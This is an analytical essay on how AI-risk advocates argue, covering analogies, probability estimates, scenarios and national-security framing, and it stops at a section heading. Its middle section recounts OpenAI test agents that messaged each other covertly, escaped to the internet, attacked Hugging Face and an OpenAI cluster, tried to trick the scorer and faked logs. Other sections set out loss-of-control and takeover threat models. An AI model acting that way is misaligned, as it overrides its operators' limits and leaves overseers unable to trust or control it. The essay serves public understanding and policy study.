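A more ordinary example explains goals better. Soares defines intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, and describes someone who wants milk, finds the road closed and takes another route to the shop. He then argues that a powerful AI could achieve most objectives more fully by transforming the world, and that humans would not survive most transformations. His host asked whether that included people in remote parts of the Amazon, and he said it did. The argument doesn't require an AI to be conscious or to hate anyone, though many people assume it does. Hold These Truths (2023), Dan Crenshaw's podcast, advertised Yudkowsky's July appearance as a discussion of what might happen if AI "becomes self-aware and unconstrained", from programs that blackmail people to self-replicating nanorobots. People who think the danger is self-awareness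 can dismiss it by denying that machines are ever conscious. Hinton avoided this problem in Toronto by using no analogy, saying that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things".

Soares also compares AI development to an aeroplane without landing gear. Its engineers promise to build the gear during the flight, give themselves an 80% chance of success and invite everyone aboard. The technical claim is that nobody has a reliable method for controlling superintelligence and that companies are counting on finding one as they go. The comparison shows why the builders should have to prove their case. But anyone can check whether an aeroplane has landing gear, whereas researchers disagree about how well present methods of control will work on stronger systems. Shapira compares the task to a first rocket launch by people who know only a little about rockets. This conveys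 well that many things must go right, but early rocket engineers could learn from failed launches, and a catastrophe with superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Comparisons with bridges and drugs generally support a milder demand, that companies should show a product is safe before they release it. These comparisons suit the risk of misuse better than the risk of losing control of an AI system. Engineers can calculate the loads on a bridge from well-tested physics, and drug companies can try a new medicine on a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands of patients, but nobody knows how to run a small trial of an AI system that might disable the people testing it.

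### Incidents and laboratory tests

Advocates cite incidents as evidence that training already produces behaviour nobody asked for. On The Great Simplification, Soares mentioned chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. A chatbot says no when asked whether it should do this, but it may still do it after a long conversation with a troubled teenager.

Retellings of a test can easily leave out its conditions. Soares told Persuasion that AI systems had tried to avoid being shut down only in "somewhat contrived lab conditions". In Digital Watch's summary, Hinton says current models are already attempting to blackmail engineers, with no such qualification. Details can also change the meaning of a real event. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) that wrote scripts to secretly copy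 outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions.

Soares counts Grok's MechaHitler episode and cases of psychosis linked to chatbots as support for predictions in his book. These incidents do support the prediction that AI will act in ways its makers did not intend, but almost any malfunction would support a prediction that broad. The further claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone needs separate arguments.

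### What happened at Hugging Face

Advocates now cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face more than any other incident, and it is unusually well documented. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and obtained a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public, did not know whose agents they were, and reported the intrusion to the police. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the agents were its own. Because Hugging Face had reported the attack before OpenAI said anything, the incident can't have been a publicity stunt by OpenAI.

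OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on 26 August. The company had been running a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who investigated the incident, says in *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026) that the test's designers believe 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. She also says that OpenAI had trained its agents to persist even when a task looks impossible.

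The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. They found a way to leave messages for each other and then to get onto the internet. Cotra counts about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the outside investigation. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

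The agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI first said, in July, that the models had been looking for the answers to the test, but within four hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. They still wanted to trick the scorer because they had read that it would also check how they got their answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

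The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster. The company began investigating only then, after an alert. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what this meant. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or products. It blames several tendencies in the models, including cheating that training had reinforced and a readiness to adopt goals from other agents.

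Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment from the company and had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. The investigation's remit did not include how far the agents got into OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI is the only source on that question.

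### What speakers made of it

Soares discussed the incident with NPR, the American public radio network, two days after OpenAI's admission. Iowa Public Radio's *OpenAI models hacked into another AI company by themselves* (2026) likens the test to a closed-book exam. The comparison makes the cheating easy to understand but can obscure the fact that the exam was in hacking, and the article does not mention that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. Soares said that the models had to invent techniques "not known to humans". OpenAI confirms that they exploited previously unknown software flaws, which is impressive but not quite the same as inventing new techniques.

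He also said that nobody had told the models to cheat and that they "didn't care". This is mostly fair as shorthand for what the agents did. Some of them noted in their written reasoning that an attack on an outside company was probably unauthorised, and went ahead. One paused, then resumed after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. But "didn't care" sounds like a fixed character trait. A listener would not guess that OpenAI had rewarded cheating and persistence during training, which is something a company can try to change.

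In a July interview that is still online, Soares called it lucky that the AIs seemed unable to cover their tracks. He understated the danger on this point, though he could not have known it then. A month later, Greenblatt reported that agents had tried to alter records of their actions and had faked the output of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts. The fakes that the investigators saw were obvious trials, and the agents mostly meant to fool the scorer and only rarely people.

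Stuart Russell erred in the other direction. According to Hindustan Times, he told a summit in India in November that the agents had broken into Hugging Face and then "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well". He had the order of events right, but OpenAI reports the takeover of one research cluster, and someone who hears "a large part of OpenAI" may imagine agents running the company. Russell had just said, more carefully, that OpenAI had lost control of a big chunk of its computing infrastructure. Shapira went further in *OpenAI's BOMBSHELL Hack* (2026), saying that OpenAI's engineers were "totally in the dark" about what their "demon spawn" was doing. Some of OpenAI's staff had in fact seen part of the activity weeks earlier, which is arguably worse for the company.

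Christiano made more limited claims. He told BetaKit that this and similar incidents had caused "very small-scale harms", and that the same behaviour in much more powerful systems might cause irreversible ones. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), summarising his lectures, says that the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. Christiano and his critics disagree about whether these very large differences would disappear with more capable agents, and the incident alone can't settle it.

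Security specialists tended to blame the test. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University called OpenAI "maybe a little sloppy" in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, and Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said that OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from the internet entirely. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI" and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. The distinction is useful, but poor isolation explains only how the agents could get out, not why hundreds of them attacked another company afterward.

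### A stated probability

In his first lecture, Christiano spoke of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He declined to give a precise figure, saying that any number was "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the American military. He thinks many people would probably die, but he would call it a takeover even if nobody did.

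Numerical estimates still circulate, but they refer to different events. Infobae reports Christiano's estimates from September, and Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) includes another from his interview with Patel. Hinton's estimate comes from La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026).

| Speaker | Event | Period | Estimate |
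|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | AI causes human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover, if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can | Not stated | About 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI able to overthrow a government exists, if nobody slows down | 1 year | About 33% |

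The 50% figure is the most likely to mislead. Christiano compared the risk to a coin flip only for the case in which the world takes the fastest and easiest route, and said he hoped the real probability was much lower. If, for illustration, the chance of that route were 20% and the risk on any other were 5%, the overall risk would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast loosened the condition, putting the risk at perhaps 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions", and then dropped it, speaking only of driving the risk down from 50%.

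Christiano also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. This implies a probability, though few people in the room probably heard it as one. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there, so an AI accident would have to be at least about that likely. The statement makes the danger personal, but it leaves out the period it covers and the condition it depends on.

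Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed a 10% estimate by Hinton as "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker. Huang is right about the method, and Christiano says much the same about his own numbers, but this doesn't justify a lower estimate, which would be just as subjective. Shapira avoids the problem by calling doom the default outcome if people build superintelligence without knowing how to control it, although his own estimate is 50%. One person in his audience warned that "by default we are doomed" might be unclear to anyone who had not already thought about it.

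### A dated scenario

*AI 2027* uses a story to explain a claim about feedback. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can help build better systems, which do the research even faster. Unlike a probability, a story can show the order in which things might happen and who might make the decisions. In Kokotajlo's story, a race between the United States and China leads companies to take risks and may end in an AI takeover.

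A detailed story also tends to seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The date in the scenario's title is another problem. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) ran in The New York Times in May 2025 under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". By September, Kokotajlo was telling Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a human can, might arrive by 2029. He was right to revise his forecast, but the scenario's title could not change with it, and critics will be able to quote it in 2028.

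Soares avoids dates for this reason. He told The Great Simplification about Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later saw that the world was "headed for ruin", but could not have predicted that the first bomb would fall in 1945. The comparison is fair, but Szilard is famous because he was right. A warning with no date can never be proved wrong, and a legislator who hears one may reasonably put off acting until next year.

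Christiano relies on trends instead. In his second lecture, according to Infobae, he cited a test made of jobs that take freelance workers about 10 hours. The share that AI systems could do acceptably had risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes the question he drew from this: "what if the same thing happened in machine learning?" Listeners can check a trend more easily than a story, but they still have to trust his claim that it will continue. He admits that research on AI is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power.

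### How much to say

All these devices can describe either the worst outcome or a milder one, and advocates disagree about which to choose. Many who work in policy talk about smaller, more familiar dangers because extinction sounds like science fiction, and they have a point. Spider's Web's *Człowiek od OpenAI ostrzega* (2026) began its report on Christiano by conceding that the natural reaction is to roll one's eyes, though it went on to say that he deserved a hearing. It also assured readers that the Hugging Face attack was "not Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Below Hugging Face's own disclosure, readers were soon debating which *Terminator* film the attack resembled. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel took the cautious approach and, according to Hindustan Times, described loss of control as a practical threshold that a system might cross, not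 as a science-fiction doomsday.

Soares argues in *A case for courage* that this kind of caution often backfires, because listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed by his own belief and treat the belief as embarrassing. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the most extreme danger his companions would mention was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

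Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had urged the drafters to mention extinction explicitly and demand much stronger rules. A friend of his who helped write the bill thought it failed because it was already slightly too controversial. Soares thought it failed because politicians saw it as ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry. He found it almost suspicious to respond to the end of the world with a reporting requirement. He concedes that the defeat fits both explanations.

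The reception of Soares's book is slightly better evidence. He and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised it in private would do so publicly. Perhaps they found the argument convincing but still thought it risky to repeat. Yudkowsky and Soares have also presented their thesis to sceptical hosts without softening it, as in American Compass' *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?*, a conservative podcast. This shows that such hosts are willing to hear the argument, but not that they agree with it.

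Some of the best objections came from readers who share Soares's concern. One pointed out that a speaker can be frank without believing that everyone will die, and should state with confidence what she does believe. Soares's view allows for this, because he thinks a speaker who talks about terrorists and biological weapons is being cowardly only if she is more worried about superintelligence. Another reader warned that people have learned to ignore anyone who says that a tiny risk deserves attention because the consequences would be enormous. Soares agreed, and blamed advocates who retreat to that argument when they think the risk is large. A third, who had once been criticized for presenting a contentious claim as obvious in a talk, said that doing so annoys people and that it is better to state the fear plainly and admit that it may sound strange. Soares accepted most of that too, so they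 disagree less about tone than about whether a speaker or a bill should name the worst outcome.

His friend still doubts that a franker SB 1047 would have done better, since bluntness that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023. What counts as science fiction has changed again since 2025. Simon Willison, a software developer who is not an AI risk advocate, titled a 2026 piece *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Advocates can now cite a real case of AI agents escaping from a test and attacking another company, though they still have to ask people to imagine extinction.

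## How the national security argument is built

The US government has no department for superintelligence, but several of its departments already deal with spies, terrorists and arms races. Advocates who present AI as a national security issue describe the danger in terms those departments use. People can then worry about a threat such as a stolen weapon without having to imagine the end of the world. The advocates disagree about what officials should do next, and some of their proposals would stop others from working.

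### The parts of a security claim

International relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in a 1998 book. They asked what happens when a speaker calls something a security problem, whether or not it is one. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) breaks the theory into five parts. A speaker tells an audience that a threat endangers the survival of something the audience values, and asks for measures that go beyond ordinary politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers. If the audience agrees, the speaker can take measures the audience would not normally tolerate. An audience may accept a claim about an imaginary threat or reject one about a real threat.

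*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report for the US State Department, has all five parts. The speakers are three members of Gladstone AI. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the department hired Gladstone in November 2022, when the firm had four people and had been founded only the year before, to write such reports and brief officials. The three want to protect American national security and, in the worst case, the human species. The threats are the "weaponization" of AI and loss of control. The measures start with interim safeguards, which the executive branch would impose quickly because events could overtake an ordinary policymaking process. Congress would then create an agency with the power to license AI development, set criminal penalties and define emergency powers.

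The report's first audience was the officials who had commissioned it. The public then heard of it through headlines like TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The full headline accurately attributes the warning to a government-commissioned report, but a hurried reader might think the government had reached this conclusion itself. The report's first page states that its views are not those of the State Department.

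Some measures in the plan are ordinary. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug and aircraft makers already report their test results to the state, and nobody had to declare an emergency first. But they think the government would probably need securitization to register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain level of ability. A campaign for milder rules can therefore choose whether to mention security.

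### Threat language and risk language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also studied how influential Americans talk about AI and security. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, from scientific and technical organisations and experts, and from CNN and The New York Times. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

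The paper distinguishes two kinds of security language. Threat language names an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures, as in "China is about to steal our best models." Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm later and calls for precautions such as monitoring and safety margins, as in "Models this capable may leak, so companies should meet a security standard." Two of the 25 texts used neither kind and were only about how much security is worth paying for.

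The counts suggest these ways of talking lead to different policies. The code for regulation appeared with "catastrophic" 19 times and with "adversary" once. The code for militarization appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic".

Two government documents show the contrast. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization accounts for 10.67% of the codes and regulation for 3.34%. The report mentions China 696 times. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization accounts for 1.60% and regulation for 20.32%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes mainly from the institutions, since a security commission's job is to look for enemies. They also consider whether the politics of each administration explains it, but find the evidence inconclusive. These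 two documents can't settle the matter, because the commission reported during Trump's first term, so both the institution and the administration differ.

Speakers also differ over whom they want to protect. Most of the scientists and technical organisations speak of humanity, as the Center for AI Safety did in its one-sentence statement on extinction, while others speak of a nation or an alliance. A speaker worried about humanity can see China as a possible partner, but one worried about America sees it as the most likely source of the danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite research by Nathan Sears, who blames rivalry between great powers for the failure of most earlier attempts to treat a danger to all of humanity as a security threat.

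Measures that a country takes for its own security can also make other countries safer. A government that makes its companies screen orders for dangerous DNA protects foreigners as well as its own citizens. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the whole world became safer. But a government that fears a rival may also put AI into its weapons faster and with less care.

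Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments should prefer risk language to threat language and, in time, handle AI through ordinary policymaking. They concede that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem permanent. Their conclusion is sensible, but it rests more on securitization theory than on their counts. They picked the texts for relevance and influence rather than at random, all the texts come from the United States, and only two outlets represent the press. A long document can also dominate the totals. Most importantly, they counted what speakers wrote but did not measure whether anyone accepted it, which in the theory decides whether securitization has happened.

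### Four arguments

Speakers who call AI a national security problem may be making any of four arguments, and they often run them together.

| Argument | Premises | Inference | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | AI reduces the skill needed for biological and cyber attacks. Some people want to carry them out, and defences lag behind. | Wide access to the most capable AI is dangerous. | Keep dangerous models, and the chips that run them, away from terrorists and hostile states. |
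| Theft | Advanced AI gives its owner a military advantage. American companies can't keep foreign spies out. | A rival can steal the advantage. | Secure laboratories and data centres, and restrict exports of chips. |
| Loss of control | Companies and armed forces are coming to rely on AI that they can't reliably control. | A country's own AI can endanger it. | Test for this, pay for research on control, and hold back systems that fail. |
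| Instability | A state may fear that a rival's AI project will leave it defenceless, and it can sabotage the project. | A dash for superiority may provoke an attack. | Deter such projects and keep talking to rivals. |

### Misuse

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the misuse argument in detail. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Their main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group could do far more harm if an AI system helped it design a pathogen, find the materials and spread the pathogen, because pathogens copy themselves. They note that some AI systems without safeguards already beat experts on many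 virology tests.

They also describe a hacker who makes digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes until the power surges burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

The argument has spread well beyond AI risk advocates. In August 2026, the podcast Software Engineering Daily (2026) interviewed Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations about chemical and biological weapons. The episode's introduction described step-by-step guidance from AI as documented fact and no longer a fear "confined to the AI doomer crowd".

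The biological case is weakest at the step from guidance to a working weapon. A virology test measures how well a system answers questions, but it doesn't show that a beginner with the system's help could grow a virus, keep it alive and release it without getting infected first. The cyber case is stronger here because an AI system can carry out the attack itself, as Claude did for the hackers who targeted government ministries. But breaking into a ministry's computers doesn't show that an AI system could black out a country. Hendrycks and colleagues also admit that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can hold up fairly well. They worry more about power and water systems that may go unrepaired for years.

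Their policy also has a gap. Tracking chips makes it harder for a terrorist group to train or run a large model, but the group could still rent access to one or use a small one. A rule that binds only American companies achieves little if a group can download an equally capable model from abroad.

### Theft

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the theft argument famous. As a researcher at OpenAI, he criticised the company's security in an internal memo, and OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking. In June 2024 he published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) summarises its reasoning. AI has improved steadily as developers have used more computing power, so superintelligence may well arrive before the end of the decade. Before then, AI systems will take over AI research, with millions of copies working at computer speed. A frightening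 demonstration or an attack will then alarm the security agencies, and the president will consider proposals that now seem outrageous, even nationalising the laboratories.

In Aschenbrenner's essay, the United States represents the "free world" and China is the chief threat to it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that Aschenbrenner founded an AI investment firm, which might influence his views.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone spent a year working out how a government superintelligence project could be run and defended. They interviewed over 100 specialists and toured data centres with former special forces operators. They think China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. A researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable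 to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that they also learned of an attack that stole intellectual property from a big American company's data centre, and of another that would have shut a similar centre for months if it had worked.

In the argument's most alarming scenario, an American laboratory comes close to superintelligence, China copies what it needs and quietly sabotages the laboratory, and Chinese companies then finish developing the technology. If this is right, an American company that races ahead without better security is doing part of China's development work.

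Others have since made parts of the case. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, testified to a House committee about what he called China's illicit campaign to acquire American AI. Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate that Chinese models have lagged American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap doesn't show how much China has stolen, because its own engineers are also very good. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) says most leading laboratories could not yet keep out the most capable states, and it has drafted a security standard for the laboratories. It also warns that the models themselves may be an insider threat.

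Readers can check only some of the evidence. Harris and Harris cite public cases, including a former Google engineer who took trade secrets and hackers who targeted OpenAI's staff, so the spying is real. Their claim that China is inside every laboratory depends on anonymous interviews, and they blacked out parts of the published report.

A deeper problem is that superintelligence may not give its owner an advantage. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an April 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris said it was not clear that a superintelligence would help a country much under current conditions, because the system would do "its own thing". In that case, stealing one would lead to disaster instead of an advantage. There is still good reason to secure the models, because each additional owner is another who could lose control of one. But this reason applies to careless American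 companies as much as to China.

The brothers know this, and call the problem "over-constrained". They believe that control may fail, but also that no deal with China is possible for now, because neither side could verify it. In 2024 they proposed an international agency to monitor AI safeguards. In their 2025 report they wrote that any national project should include operations to disrupt rival projects. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, mentioned that millions of people had heard the brothers on Joe Rogan's show the year before. He read the 2025 report as a reason to avoid such a project and try to rebuild trust, since he thinks Americans have much more in common with Chinese people than with AI systems. Listeners who accept the theft argument could reasonably draw either conclusion. Opponents of regulation draw a third, that rules would slow America down.

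### Loss of control

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government must prepare to defend itself against its own country's AI, as well as the foreigners and criminals it normally prepares for. They describe three ways people could lose control of AI. Companies and armies might gradually hand over decisions to it because those that refused would fall behind. One person might deliberately release a dangerous system. Or automated AI research might advance faster than the safeguards.

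Hendrycks and colleagues use some arithmetic to illustrate how people could lose control of AI. Suppose one AI system does excellent AI research at 100 times human speed, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. Together, the copies do the work of a million researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues don't assume this would make progress a million times faster, but they say even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of development into a year. They think people would probably lose control under those conditions.

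They argue that a state might take such a risk because its officials may fear defeat by a rival more, and that officials might accept a risk of 10% or higher. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times the three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton set as acceptable before the first atomic test.

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a more modest claim that is easier for a defence official to accept. It begins with a failure of ordinary software in 1991, when a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile and 28 American soldiers died. The armed forces learned to test such systems, but a neural network may learn the wrong goal and still pass its tests.

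CNAS gives the example of an AI agent trained to reach a coin at the end of an obstacle course. The coin was always on the right, so the agent learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. A targeting system with the same fault would become more dangerous as it improved, because it would get better at finding the wrong targets. Testing is also becoming less reliable. In some tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with under 10% for the previous version.

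Military use adds another difficulty, because companies train their models to be honest and harmless, while armed forces need systems that keep secrets, deceive enemies and help to use force, but only when authorised. CNAS wants agencies to run exercises that assume a model is working against its operators, and to buy from at least two developers so that one model can check another. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that also funds work on AI risk, paid for the paper, though CNAS says it controls its own conclusions.

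Much of the evidence in the CNAS paper came from artificial experiments, and CNAS acknowledges that models had behaved worse in these than in real use. The attack on Hugging Face four months later largely answered that objection. But it did not show that an AI system could threaten the state, which is a larger claim than that a weapon could fail. To support the larger claim, Hendrycks and colleagues use a scenario much like Stuart Russell's, in which an AI uses robots to spread pathogens. They write that if even one powerful system got loose, people might never regain control. This assumes that nobody else has a comparable system to use against it. They may be right, but an official could accept everything in the CNAS paper without accepting this.

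### Instability

Hendrycks and colleagues next ask what a state would do if it saw a rival about to build superintelligence. The rival might become able to find every nuclear submarine or stop every missile, or it might lose control of the system and harm everyone. Either way, the state would have a motive to stop the project, and it would have the means, from cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to missile strikes on data centres. Each side knows this, so each should hesitate to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists. To keep it stable, they advise states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see some of what happens inside.

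The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on timing. A state that retaliates against a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened, but under MAIM it must strike first, based on what it thinks a rival's AI will soon be able to do. Suppose spies assess 400 AI projects, of which 20 are about to give their owner superiority, and the spies are right 95% of the time. They will correctly flag 19 of the 20, but also 19 of the 380 harmless ones. Half of the attacks would then hit harmless projects, and the states attacked might well retaliate.

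Hendrycks and colleagues use the argument against two other policies. One is an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended in 2024. They imagine a desert compound visible to satellites and staffed largely by Chinese nationals, since so many of the top researchers are Chinese. They doubt that China would wait for the project to finish. Harris and Harris share many of these fears but treat sabotaging rivals as part of running such a project well, while Hendrycks and colleagues see the threat of sabotage as the reason not to start one.

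They also reject a voluntary moratorium, partly because nobody could verify it. This conflicts with their own proposal, since a spy who can watch a project closely enough to time an attack could probably also report a broken treaty. Their stronger objection is that a moratorium would begin when tests found dangerous abilities such as hacking, which are the abilities that armed forces want.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, prefers what he calls managed competition. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he said that the United States should "compete like hell", keep its lead in AI and deny China the best chips. He also said that the two governments should talk constantly, so that a mistake doesn't turn into a war. He opened a dialogue with China on AI risk while in office. He expects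 neither side to win outright and thinks no grand bargain can end the rivalry, which he called a chronic condition. He also thinks it is too early to borrow a framework from nuclear deterrence. 80,000 Hours later rebroadcast the interview.

Sullivan sorts AI questions into security, economic, social and existential ones, and said the last were "too imponderable at the moment" for him to focus on. He did not dismiss them, though, and according to The Cognitive Revolution he had passed *AI 2027* around widely and called people to ask how accurate it was. He thinks a government that learns to handle cyberattacks and lost jobs will be better prepared for anything worse.

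Labenz objected that this assumes there is enough time. The objection is serious because diplomats need years to build the habits Sullivan describes, and an automated research programme like the one in *AI 2027* might not leave them that long. Labenz also asked whether denying chips to China might corner it, as the American oil embargo cornered Japan in 1941. Sullivan replied that limits on the most advanced chips were much narrower than an oil embargo, and that he had seen no sign that China meant to fight over them. His answer is reassuring about 2025, but China would have more reason to fight if it came to believe that superintelligence was close and that it was going to lose. Sullivan has not softened on the rivalry itself, and in *The Tech High Ground* (2026) he calls technology its central front.

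### Secrecy and military control

Some critics think talk of national security makes AI more dangerous. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) compare today's AI developers unfavourably with the nuclear engineers of the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, held that engineers should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, a figure the public could debate. Safety engineers still use numerical limits. Their strictest standard level allows a protective system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

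AI companies offer nothing so definite. They may promise to show that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what counts as one or what probability would be too high. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that talk of an arms race and of extinction helps developers get away with this vagueness, because it makes speed seem vital and lets developers decide how much risk other people should bear. When the customer is an army, military classification adds to corporate secrecy, and outsiders can check very little.

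The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, as quoted by CNAS, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Wæver, one of the founders of securitization theory, warned long ago that states may use security as an excuse to expand their own power. Labenz had a similar worry, that the Harris brothers' plans would compromise American values and put too much power in too few hands.

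The criticism fits the Pentagon better than it fits most AI risk advocates. Khlaaf and Myers West blame "AI safety" organisations along with the companies, but people who want to halt work on superintelligence are not asking for weaker standards. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to stay close to Compton's three in a million, which is stricter than anything the industry has offered. Khlaaf and Myers West also treated autonomous harm by AI models as speculation, which is harder to do now that OpenAI's agents have attacked another company.

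Supporters of the security approach reply that some of the work needs a state, because a company can't run its own counterintelligence service or read a foreign government's messages. Harris and Harris report that officials know little about what the laboratories can do, and a former researcher told them that companies try to stop staff from talking to the government. Security agencies could change that. Even Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who prefer ordinary regulation, think mobilizing one government's security apparatus is easier than starting with a treaty. They note that states first gave up biological weapons for their own security and negotiated the ban afterward.

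The reply is convincing about theft, because some of these agencies catch spies. It is fairly convincing about biological weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret for good reason. The agencies have no such advantage on loss of control. CNAS urges the government to hire alignment specialists and support independent evaluators, because developers have conflicts of interest and no single organisation will catch every fault. Evaluators need access to the models and to records of what has gone wrong. Researchers learned a lot from the Hugging Face attack because two companies published accounts of it and outsiders read the transcripts. They might never hear of a similar attack inside a classified programme.

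## How the race with China is used against regulation, and how the public weighs it

The race argument is that a country must develop AI fast because a rival, usually China, will otherwise get ahead. People who fear that China will steal American models usually ask for tighter security at AI laboratories. Opponents of regulation cite the same rivalry to argue that safety rules would help China win.

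### The argument at its strongest

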